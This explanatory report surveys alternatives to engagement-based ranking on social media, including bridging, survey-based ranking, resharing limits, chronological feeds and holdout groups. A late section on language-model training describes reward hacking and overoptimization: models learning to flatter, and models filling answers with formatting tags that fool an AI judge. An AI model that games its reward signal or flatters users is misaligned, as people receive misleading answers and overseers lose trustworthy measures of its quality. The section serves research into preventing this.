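Asking users which feed is best may not avoid these difficulties. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024) describes an experiment in which about 500 Americans voted on 72 short arguments about six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The others were predictions that later proved true or false, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

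Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on each topic before and after reading three of the arguments. The researchers varied how they picked the three. A personalized engagement feed showed liberals and conservatives the arguments that their own side had upvoted most. A bridging feed showed the arguments with the most even balance of upvotes from the two sides. An "intelligence-based" feed showed arguments that the other side liked and the reader's own side tended to pass over.

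The final version of *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2026) reports that the personalized engagement feed left people with more polarized and less accurate beliefs than any other feed. Yet participants rated that feed's posts as more insightful, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, so choosing a feed by surveying users on how insightful the posts were would have favored the one that left them with the least accurate beliefs.

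Bridging did less well. It increased consensus on some topics and not on others, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) stresses that no approach was best everywhere. The version tested was crude because it rewarded an even balance of votes, so an argument with three upvotes from each side would beat one with 100 from one side and 80 from the other. The 2024 paper also reports its comparisons without significance tests, and reading three posts in one sitting is very different from using a feed every day.

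Burton and colleagues also raise a more fundamental problem, which is that people can agree on the wrong answer to a factual question, such as how far the sea will rise by 2100. A group whose members disagree can be more accurate on average than one that has converged. A bridging feed cannot distinguish a compromise between two opinions from a compromise between a fact and an error.

### Are the effects too small to matter?

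A narrowing of 1.5 points in a gap of 40 is small. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap in the United States has been growing by about 0.6 points a year, so the change would undo roughly two and a half years of growth. The comparison is fair, but it sounds impressive mainly because the yearly growth is slow. Short exercises designed to reduce partisan hostility produce an average improvement of 5.4 points, although the effects tend to fade and someone has to recruit participants.

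The researchers argue more convincingly that their experiment reached only a small part of what people saw, because the extension did not work on phones. Their data support this, since participants spent an average of eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites in the browser, while half said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day. Piccardi and colleagues told participants in their experiment to use X daily in the browser. Those participants had the feed open for an average of 44 minutes a day, and the effect was larger. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments also changed the feed in different ways.

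The other two replies concern what would happen if a platform changed the feed for everyone. People who are less polarized tend to share less polarizing material, so the benefit could spread from user to user. Politicians and journalists would also have a reason to write more constructive posts if those posts reached more readers. Both effects are plausible, and the second could be the largest, but the experiment could not measure either. It changed the feeds of only a few thousand scattered people, which gave politicians no reason to write differently.

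The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team also calls the effects of an algorithmic change permanent and potentially compounding. The treatment lasted six months, which is unusually long for this field and probably long enough for any novelty to wear off. But the main estimate combines a survey from just before the election with one from January, so it does not show whether the effect was growing. Nobody has reported what happened after the extension was gone.

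### Does bridging favor the bland and the center?

Bridging could fill a feed with posts that nobody minds, which might make it pleasant but useless. Milli, Thorburn and colleagues examined this risk in *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, using data on 70 million links shared on Facebook. A simple form of bridging raised the quality of the websites at the top of the ranking, but it could also push down links about controversial topics. The objection carries weight partly because Thorburn helped develop the idea of bridging, and both Thorburn and Milli worked on *Diverse Approval*.

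An invented example using the Polis formula shows the cause. If 60% of each party like a dog video, it scores 0.36. Even the fairest article on immigration might be liked by only 40% of each party and score 0.16, so a single ranking would place it below the video. If articles on immigration are ranked only against each other, the fairest one comes first. Milli and colleagues accordingly suggest that bridging may need to take account of the topic. *Diverse Approval* did this roughly, by replacing political posts with other political posts and keeping politics at 15% of the feed or more. A feed can therefore use bridging without driving out politics, but only if someone decides how much politics it should contain.

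The criticism that bridging favors the political center is harder to answer. *Challenging Stereotypes* filtered out strongly partisan posts at both ends of the spectrum, and *Add News* took half its posts from moderate sources. A position unpopular with one party today would get less exposure in such a feed, even if its supporters argued for it courteously and turned out to be right. Scoring the text avoids part of this problem, because a radical proposal can be compassionate and well reasoned. But the classifier also lowers the scores of posts that express moral outrage, which some injustices deserve.

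Stray and colleagues reply that they aim to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it or enforce consensus. Their main outcomes did not include people's positions on issues, so those outcomes can't show whether the algorithms changed those positions. The Bluesky experiment offers some reassurance, because it found no detectable change in how extreme people's positions were.

Chenyan Jia, who worked on the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, told Northeastern University that concerns about censorship led the team not to remove any posts from people's feeds. But participants whose feeds pushed hostile posts down saw 91% fewer of them, so the difference between ranking a post lower and removing it matters less to the post's author than to the researchers. Ranking by engagement also keeps most posts out of view, and the people affected never voted for it. Ovadya proposes letting them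 decide what recommendation systems should reward.

Some members of the Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software that will let users of Bluesky and related apps choose a prosocial feed or design their own. This avoids imposing a ranking on anyone, and the feeds could reach people on their phones. But it will be a weak test of the claim about creators, because they have little reason to adapt to a feed that only a minority of their readers have chosen.

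## Ranking by what users say they value

Bridging judges a post by how other people react to it. A platform can also ask users what they think of the posts they see and rank by their answers. Item-level surveys have questions about one specific item, such as whether a video was worth the viewer's time, while user-level surveys have questions about someone's overall experience, attitudes or well-being. Item-level surveys are the kind companies build into their rankings, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind the 2024 paper by Cunningham and colleagues said they were already using them.

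### From a few answers to a score for every post

The company shows a one-question survey after a small, random share of views. It then trains a model to predict the answers from data about the user, the post and the user's past behavior. The model can estimate how any user would answer about any post, even if that user has never seen a survey. Jonathan Stray, who worked on the 2024 paper, says in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024) that this sounds ridiculous but uses the same technology as predicting whether someone will click.

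TikTok adds the predictions to its existing ranking score, according to Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*. In simplified notation:

score(u, i) = E(u, i) + v₁ · S₁(u, i) + … + vₖ · Sₖ(u, i)

E is the score from predicted actions such as likes and follows. Each S is the predicted probability that the user would give a particular survey answer, and each v is the weight of that answer.

In the invented example of the hiking photo and the insulting political post, the photo scored 0.26 and the insult 0.48 when a reply had a weight of 8. Suppose the model now also predicts a 70% chance that the user would call the photo worth their time and a 30% chance for the insult. If this prediction has a weight of 1, the photo rises to 0.96 and the insult to 0.78, so the photo ranks first. With a weight of 0.5, the scores are 0.61 and 0.63, so the insult still ranks first.

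Random sampling makes survey answers useful. Cunningham and colleagues note that a small fraction of users and posts commonly accounts for most engagement, so a model trained on clicks mainly reflects the tastes of the most active people. People can also like or report posts strategically to influence what others see. In a random survey, the platform chooses whom to ask and about which post, which makes it much harder for an organized group to flood the results. Survey answers can also be more specific than a like, which doesn't show whether someone who liked a celebrity's picture from the Grammys cares about the awards, the artist or the dress.

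### Few answers, and sensitive to wording

A platform can survey users at random, but it can't control which of them respond. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, shows its questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and users click on fewer than 2% of those questionnaires (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). That is less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

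People who answer may also differ from people who don't. TikTok trains a second model to predict how likely a user is to respond, and weights each answer by one divided by that probability. Suppose the app surveys 1,000 keen users, of whom 10% answer, and 1,000 reluctant ones, of whom 2% answer. If 80 of the 100 keen respondents and 8 of the 20 reluctant ones liked their video, the raw approval rate is 88 out of 120, or 73%. Weighting each keen answer by 10 and each reluctant one by 50 lowers the rate to 60%, which is correct if the respondents in each group are typical of it. The method can't correct for differences that the model has no data on. If irritated viewers answer more often than contented ones who look the same in the data, the weighted rate will still be too low.

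Kuaishou asks users about a video only after they have watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so it learns little about videos that people immediately swipe away. Meta's researchers also asked about skipped videos in a study described below.

The predictions are rough. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models typically reach a correlation of about 0.2 with users' actual answers, which is roughly 4% of the variation. Several platforms found that the same model worked better for some topics or users than for others. Weak predictions can still improve a feed on average because the software applies them to so many candidate posts, but they will misjudge many individual posts.

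Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that a survey-trained model correctly predicted whether a video matched a user's interests 71.5% of the time, up from 59.5% for the rule it replaced. When the model predicted a match, it was right 63.2% of the time, and it identified 66.1% of the videos that did match. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.4 between the model's yes-or-no predictions and users' answers, compared with about 0.14 for the old rule.

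The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. Several workshop participants had found large differences between asking whether a post makes someone angry and asking whether it would make people angry. Five-point scales rarely produce answers other than 4 or 5. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, which may be why YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding."

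Different questions get different answers, so a company partly chooses what to optimize when it chooses which question to ask users. *Retentive Relevance*, a study by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compared three questions about recommended videos in 18 countries. The researchers asked people whether a video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. A model predicting whether users would come back the next day was 78% accurate without the answer about returning and 83% accurate with it. The other two answers did not significantly improve accuracy. The researchers therefore built their ranking model on the question about returning. This is a sensible way to improve retention, but it selects the stated preference closest to the company's goal.

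Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can also try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

### What changed when platforms used the answers

YouTube switched from clicks to watch time in 2012, then found that watch time also counted aimless late-night viewing. It now asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime." A model predicts ratings for everyone else, and YouTube tests it on survey answers held out of its training data. YouTube says the switch to watch time immediately cut views by 20%, but gives no comparable figure for the effect of using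 survey predictions. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being.

Cunningham and colleagues cite leaked documents about a 15-day test in 2020 in which Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them worth their time. Views of misinformation fell by 12%.

In 2022, Facebook tested a different signal, the X that lets people dismiss a post. It trained a model to predict dislike from this kind of feedback and used the surveys to check the results. Users in the test were 3.3% more likely to say posts were worth their time and 4.3% more likely to say they led to useful political discussions. Viral inflammatory content became 8 to 10% less common. Unlike a survey, the X records only the views of people who choose to press it, but the rise in survey scores suggests that it can substitute for some of the survey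 answers a platform lacks.

More recent systems use survey predictions at more stages of recommendation. On Facebook Reels, Meta uses them to fetch candidates as well as in the final value function. Using them earlier addresses a limit of the value function, which can only reorder the candidates it receives.

Kuaishou changes the ranking model itself instead of adding a term to its score. Li and colleagues use a training method borrowed from language models. It compares a video that a user found satisfying with one that they did not, and adjusts the ranking model to favor the satisfying one. A separate set of parameters handles the survey answers, because the much larger volume of data on clicks and watch time would otherwise outweigh them.

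| System | Question | Length or size of test | Change in survey answers | Change in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Reels (Meta) | Does the video match your interests? | More than 10 million users | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Total engagement +5.2% |
| A Meta video feed (Bakhshi and colleagues) | Will you return for more posts like this? | 14 days | – | Sessions per user +0.03%, "not interested" clicks −2.6% |
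| Kuaishou, two settings (Li and colleagues) | Are you satisfied with this video? | 7 days | Satisfied +0.5 and +0.9%, dissatisfied −1.1 and −0.7% | Watch time about +0.5% in both |
| TikTok (Yu and colleagues) | Did you like this video? Is it appropriate? | After launch | "Inappropriate" −2.06% | Reports −1.75%, dislikes −2.57% |

The results all point the same way. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by surveys helps retention. These results fill that gap, but the gains in retention are tiny. Kuaishou's measure rose by about 0.04%, and Meta's sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error nearly as large. In three of the four systems, the company also measured success partly with the same kind of survey it had trained on, so we should expect some improvement on that measure. The falls in reports and "not interested" clicks are more independent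 evidence, though Bakhshi and colleagues' model already used negative feedback to make its predictions.

Engagement also rose along with satisfaction. This may be because people engage more with a feed they like, but the survey questions may also measure something close to engagement. Li and colleagues found that users engaged more than usual with videos they said they were satisfied with, and presented this as evidence that the survey works. If questions are chosen because their answers agree with behavior, adding those answers is unlikely to do much to correct a ranking based on behavior.

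Surveys could add the most where behavioral signals conflict, for example when people watch a video to the end but rarely like it. In *Uncertainty as Remedy*, Shao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a Kuaishou model to estimate how uncertain each of its scores is when such signals conflict. Across three million samples, this uncertainty correlated at 0.65 with how far the behavioral ranking departed from users' questionnaire answers. A platform that can run only a few surveys could therefore direct some of them to videos with uncertain scores, but it would then have to correct for the non-random sampling.

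Pinterest combines in-app surveys with independent assessments of quality and has published a field guide to encourage other companies to do the same. According to MediaPost's *Pinterest Shares Ranking Secrets As It Shifts Signals*, the company warned that relying too heavily on such signals could make the experience worse. The article includes no measured effects.

### An audit of Twitter

A company that tests its own survey model has little reason to publish unwelcome side effects. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied such effects independently in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users to install a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets the engagement algorithm would have shown each person and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then rated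 all the tweets in random order, reporting, among other things, how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the newest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets were also angrier and more hostile to the other party, and left readers feeling worse about that party. The gap between engagement and stated preference was therefore concentrated in politics, which fits Facebook's decision to try its "worth your time" model on political posts.

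Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each of the roughly 20 tweets per person as 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. The new feed also did not significantly improve how readers felt about the two parties compared with the engagement feed.

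One would expect this if people sincerely enjoy seeing their opponents criticized. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study of Facebook, where ranking by stated preferences reduced favoritism toward one's own racial or religious group. People may reject a racial bias on reflection but still endorse a political one.

The simulation may understate the benefits of this ranking because it could choose from only about 20 tweets, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so there may have been few civil posts from the other side to promote. But a platform might see smaller benefits because it would have to predict people's answers, whereas the simulation used their real ones. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility toward the other party, instead of at random, the feed contained far less hostility and did not increase exposure to the reader's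 own side. This tie-breaking rule adds a judgment about what is good for society to what users say they want.

### Why feeds rarely aim at well-being

One obstacle to ranking by users' reported well-being is that the value function needs a separate prediction for each item, and a survey answer about the past month isn't tied to any particular item. A person who reports feeling low may have seen thousands of items since the last survey, and the answer doesn't show which of them, if any, affected how they feel.

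Well-being is also hard to change through ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift broad measures such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. If people rate their lives on a ten-point scale with a standard deviation of 2, that is less than a tenth of a point. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between users with its "meaningful social interactions" ranking and a six-month holdout group. Detecting such small effects takes very large samples. Even satisfaction with the platform rarely changes enough to guide a decision about a single feature.

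A small average effect can conceal a larger effect on a minority. Cunningham and colleagues note that a 1% change across all users might be a 10% change for a tenth of them, and that videos about dieting may be harmless to most people but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Experiments on individual users also miss how a ranking affects what publishers produce. The null results therefore show that changing one person's feed for a few months rarely alters how they feel about life, but they do not rule out other effects of feeds on well-being.

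Companies have had more success with narrower questions. In user-level surveys, Meta asks people whether they have encountered specific problems in the past week, such as bullying or nudity. In 2020, Instagram found that recent changes had made the bullying people reported less severe, though no less common. One platform told the workshop that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but struggled to increase teenagers' general well-being. A middle course proposed at the workshop is to ask people about their last session on the app.

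### Do people know what they value?

Stated preferences also have weaknesses. Some are aspirational. A user may call an economics lecture worthwhile because they want to be someone who watches lectures, then never open another. Others are uninformed, because people are poor judges of what they will enjoy. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes a well-known experiment in which people predicted their enjoyment of an event better when told only how a stranger had liked it than when told what the event would be. On this view, a platform with data on millions of people may predict what a user will enjoy better than the user can.

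Chen and colleagues tested this on MovieLens, a site where members rate films. They used 551 cases in which a member had guessed how they would rate a film they hadn't seen, then rated it at least a day later. The guesses correlated at 0.69 with the later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own recommender and 0.54 to 0.59 for stronger models the researchers trained. Adding the guess to the models' other inputs cut the average squared error by 26%, which suggests that people know things about their own taste that can't be learned from their past ratings.

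This result is limited because members left 98.8% of the prompts unanswered and chose for themselves which films to watch. Also, when the task was to rank one member's films, the members got 72% of pairs right and the trained models got 64 to 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most feed surveys avoid the forecasting problem because they ask about a video the person has just watched.

The objection that people's answers reflect their aspirations is harder to test, since a person might also rate a worthy film generously after seeing it. But someone who wishes they watched fewer pranks is expressing a preference about how to spend their life, and clicks don't deserve more weight just because they are easier to count. Stated intentions also carry some information. In the Meta study, users' answers about whether they would return predicted who came back the next day. People might not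 open a feed built only on aspirations, which is a reason to combine predicted answers with predicted behavior, as the deployed systems do.

Users may say on reflection that they valued a video even though it misled them, so a platform needs another source to judge whether the video was true. YouTube gives the example of viewers who report being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. The company does not want to recommend such videos, so it lets human evaluators' judgments of accuracy and authority override the survey responses.

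## Limiting how hard a metric is optimized

A company can keep its existing metric but optimize it less hard, on the theory that a proxy is least reliable at extreme values. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 internal Facebook analysis that compared posts' reach with whether users called them good or bad for the world. Users called posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2%, "good" less often than average and "bad" more often.

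Part of the problem is noise, because choosing whatever scores highest partly selects for errors in the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) analyze this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* for normally distributed values and errors. If the two vary equally, half of any gain in the score is real, however strongly the score is optimized. Noise of this kind makes the real gain smaller than the gain in the score, but it never lowers the true value. The true value can fall only if the proxy relies on a pattern that stops holding. For instance, a model may learn from its examples that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after the extra words stop helping. Limiting optimization protects mainly against this kind of failure.

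### Less weight on political posts

In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to move political posts up the feed, but kept using them for other posts. In the invented example of the hiking photo and the insulting political post, the insult scored 0.48 and the photo 0.26 when a reply had a weight of 8. Setting that weight to zero only for political posts lowers the insult's score to −0.32 and leaves the photo's at 0.26. Setting it to zero for all posts would also put the photo first, but it would lower the score of a friend's question that many people want to answer.

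Singling out certain topics makes sense because several participants in the workshop behind the 2024 paper had found a stronger link between high engagement and low quality in political and health content. Two other platforms at the workshop also modified their ranking for such content. Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter likewise found that the algorithm's choices fell short of what users wanted mainly in politics.

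Cunningham and colleagues give no measured effect for Facebook's change. The change depends on a classifier to decide what counts as political, and it removes the same boost from a careful explanation of a ballot measure as from an insult. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would phase political content back into people's feeds in a more personalized way.

### Limits on resharing and forwarding

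Workshop participants found that the link between engagement and low quality was especially strong for posts that had passed through long chains of reshares. A cap on resharing therefore limits the spread of the posts for which engagement is the least reliable proxy for quality.

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta tested an extreme limit on resharing by removing all reshared posts from the Facebook feeds of a random group of consenting users for three months. Those users saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and they clicked and reacted less. They also knew less about the news, but their political attitudes and polarization did not change significantly. Reshares evidently carry useful news as well as junk. A cap that allowed a friend's first share and blocked the tenth might keep more of the useful news, but the experiment did not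 test one.

Private messaging has no ranking formula to adjust, so WhatsApp limits forwarding. Since April 2020, users have been able to send a message that has already gone through five or more forwards to only one chat at a time. WhatsApp reported soon afterward that the number of such messages had fallen by 70%. The cap slows fast-spreading messages whether they are true or false, and the 70% figure does not show whether people came to believe fewer false claims.

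### Chronological feeds

A newest-first feed looks like the end point of this approach, with no optimization. Cunningham and colleagues collect results from several experiments that moved users to such a feed or something close to it.

| Platform | Change in use | Change in content |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Time spent −3% after 10 days, and still falling | – |
| Facebook, 2020 | Time spent −20% over three months | Untrustworthy share +70% |
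| Instagram, 2020 | Time spent −10% over three months | Untrustworthy share +20% |
| Twitter, group started in 2016 | Posts seen per day −38% | Rate of "marginally abusive" posts +8% |

The 2020 experiments were part of the same research with Meta. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that the chronological feed showed people more political content on both platforms but less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers detected no change in polarization or political attitudes.

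*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), an experiment published in Nature, suggests one reason why attitudes did not move. The researchers paid active US users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Some participants had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could separate the effect of switching the algorithm on from that of switching it off.

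Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved people's views on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. About 25% of the people who switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these views. Neither switch changed affective polarization or which party people identified with.

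Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and fewer by news organizations, and people who switched to it began following more conservative activists. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off still follows the accounts it led them to, so their chronological feed still reflects years of earlier optimization.

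This explanation is plausible but not proven. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news than the rest. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but they couldn't adjust for unmeasured ones such as a desire for control. A small sample probably doesn't explain the null result, because about 3,760 people started on the algorithmic feed and only about 1,200 on the chronological one.

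These experiments are poor tests of milder restraint because switching to a chronological feed removes more than the predictions of engagement. It also removes many of the ordinary feed's quality filters and the negative weights on hiding and reporting a post. The missing filters may explain the extra untrustworthy content on Facebook. Sorting by time also rewards frequent posting, as Ovadya objected. An outlet that posts 20 times a day gets 140 times as many places in the feed as a friend who posts once a week. If a platform made the switch for everyone, publishers would probably post even more, which an experiment on scattered viewers cannot detect. A better test would keep the filters and halve the engagement weights, then halve them again.

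The EU nevertheless requires the largest platforms to offer an alternative of this general kind. Under Article 38 of its Digital Services Act (DSA), they must provide at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behavior. A chronological feed would qualify, but so would a list of the most popular videos in the country, which would still optimize hard for an engagement metric, only without personalization.

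An option helps only the people who choose it. Cunningham and colleagues found that few users use the ranking controls that platforms offer. Before the X experiment, 24% of participants were using the chronological feed. That share is probably near the high end for such options, because the participants were active users and X showed the two feeds as neighboring tabs. Fewer people would use a setting several menus deep.

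### Reward models and the KL penalty

With a language model, researchers can increase the pressure in small steps and watch for the point where quality starts to fall. The proxy here is the reward model, which predicts human approval. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score r that accounts for their choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

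A one-point lead thus corresponds to a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. A chatbot trained to maximize this score alone might learn to exploit the reward model's errors, so developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective, which in simplified notation is:

maximize: average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

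Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, π₀ is the starting model and π is the model in training. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over π's answers. It is zero when the two models are the same, and it grows as π favors answers that π₀ seldom gave. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀.

This objective has an exact solution, in which the model multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses this solution to study how errors in the reward model spread.

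Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give an honest answer or a flattering one, and the reward model wrongly scores the flattering one one point higher. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the trained model flatters 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, it flatters more than 99.99% of the time. A strong penalty therefore limits the effect of the error, but it would limit the effect of a correct one-point preference just as much.

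### Best-of-n and the overoptimization curve

Developers can also apply pressure without any further training. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The standard approximation for how far this moves the output from the starting model is:

KL ≈ log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural, so the drift is 1.386 − 0.750 = 0.636 for n = 4 and 4.159 − 0.984 = 3.175 for n = 64. Between these two cases, the number of samples grows 16 times and the drift grows about five times. To derive the formula, we can define u as the share of all possible answers that score below a given one. The highest-scoring of n draws then has a probability density of n·uⁿ⁻¹ instead of 1, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the expression above.

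Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used this measure in 2022 to chart what happens as the pressure rises. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the human raters. Its choices trained smaller proxy models, and the researchers optimized answers against those proxies while tracking the gold score. It rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of KL, these curves fitted the results:

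best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − c · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − c · log d)

The constants a and c differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. With invented values of a = 1 and c = 0.25, the gold score for best-of-n is 0.64 at n = 4 and 0.99 at n = 64, but falls to 0.66 at n = 60,000, about the same as with four samples. The researchers fitted the best-of-n curve to data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

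Larger proxies and more training data delayed the decline. The KL penalty raised the proxy score that a model could reach at a given distance from its starting point, but it did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance. Its effect was similar to stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same progress, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for another. Developers can't avoid overoptimization by skipping the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also describes methods that train directly on people's preferences. Correcting those methods for answer length did not fix overoptimization and may have made it worse.

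### What later work has found

Research in 2026 has addressed where to set the limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, conclude that it should depend on how much data trained the reward model. In their theory, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL. Once K passes about log M, further drift brings no more real improvement and risks overoptimization. More data raises the ceiling, but slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

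Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers. The formula explained 95 to 99% of the variation in peak quality. For the smallest proxies, log M without the square root fitted about equally well, so the evidence supports slow growth more strongly than this exact curve. The gold model again stood in for people, and the experiments chose or reweighted existing answers without training a new chatbot.

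Researchers have not yet settled whether the KL penalty does more than stopping training early would. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) notes that some developers, including the teams behind the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo, have dropped the penalty for tasks where a fixed rule can check the answer. The researchers compared training on school mathematics problems with the penalty, without it, and with an alternative called gradient regularization. This method steers training away from peaks in the score where a slight change to the model would make the score drop sharply, on the theory that such peaks are often errors in the proxy.

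| Correct answers on test problems | Rule checks the answer | Another language model judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No restraint | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 75.7% | 67.8% |

These results are for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When a rule checked the answers, the KL penalty made almost no difference, and for a smaller model it lowered accuracy from 52% to 44%. When a language model was the judge, unrestrained training failed badly. In a similar run with the smaller model, the answers filled up with brackets and formatting tags that the judge wrongly scored highly. The penalty prevented most of the damage, a better result than the one from 2022, and gradient regularization did better still. However, the models were small, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could settle on a broad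 region where the proxy is consistently wrong. A bias toward flattery could be such an error, since it doesn't depend on exact wording.

Other methods try to identify where the reward model is likely to be wrong. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the score of unusual-looking answers, because a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it learned from. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging the scores of several reward models also helps. If the models' errors cancel out on average, the loss from those errors shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models.

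But errors that all the reward models share do not cancel out. If the raters prefer flattery, every reward model trained on their choices will learn to score it higher too. The experiments with gold models can't detect this, as Gao and colleagues recognized, because they define the gold model's scores as correct. A KL limit can keep training from amplifying the raters' bias to an extreme, but removing the bias requires different feedback.

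Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction q of the options that a trusted baseline would produce, instead of always taking the top one. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the baseline, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the baseline's, even from errors nobody has anticipated. With q = 1%, that means at most 100 times as much harm, which is reassuring only if the baseline is very safe. No company appears to have deployed quantilization in a product. Best-of-n has the same kind of guarantee, with n in place of 1/q, because an answer must appear among the n samples before the reward model can pick it.

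## Holdout groups and long-term outcome metrics

Limits on optimization do not change how a team decides what to launch. If it judges every change by two weeks of clicks, it will still keep whatever raises clicks. A company can wait longer and check whether people keep using the product, but few experiments run long enough for this. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts, most from online platforms, said at a workshop on the subject. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less.

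### How a holdout works

Before releasing changes, a team picks a small random share of users and keeps them on the old product. Everyone else gets each change as it launches. After six to twelve months, the team compares the two groups on an outcome such as days of use. Because the groups were chosen at random, the difference measures the combined effect of everything the team launched.

Suppose a team launches ten changes, each of which raised the number of active users by 0.2% in its own two-week test. Together, they should raise it by 2%. If the holdout shows a gain of only 0.5%, then some of the gains faded, overlapped or were due to chance. The holdout can't show which changes fell short. To find that out, a team has to withhold a single change for a long time. Sigerson and colleagues count at least seven platforms that have done so for three months or more.

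Some holdouts last much longer. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, by Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, describes one that Facebook has maintained since 2013. It contains 0.5% of users, more than 15 million people, who never see ads and don't know they are in an experiment.

### How a gain turns into a loss

A change in ranking has an immediate effect, which comes from the posts now in front of the user, and a learned effect, which comes from what the user has started to expect. Clickbait gets more clicks on the first day. People who find that the headlines keep disappointing them may later click less and open the app less often. If the learned effect builds up steadily toward a ceiling, the total after t days is:

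effect(t) = immediate effect + learned effect · (1 − 2^(−t/h))

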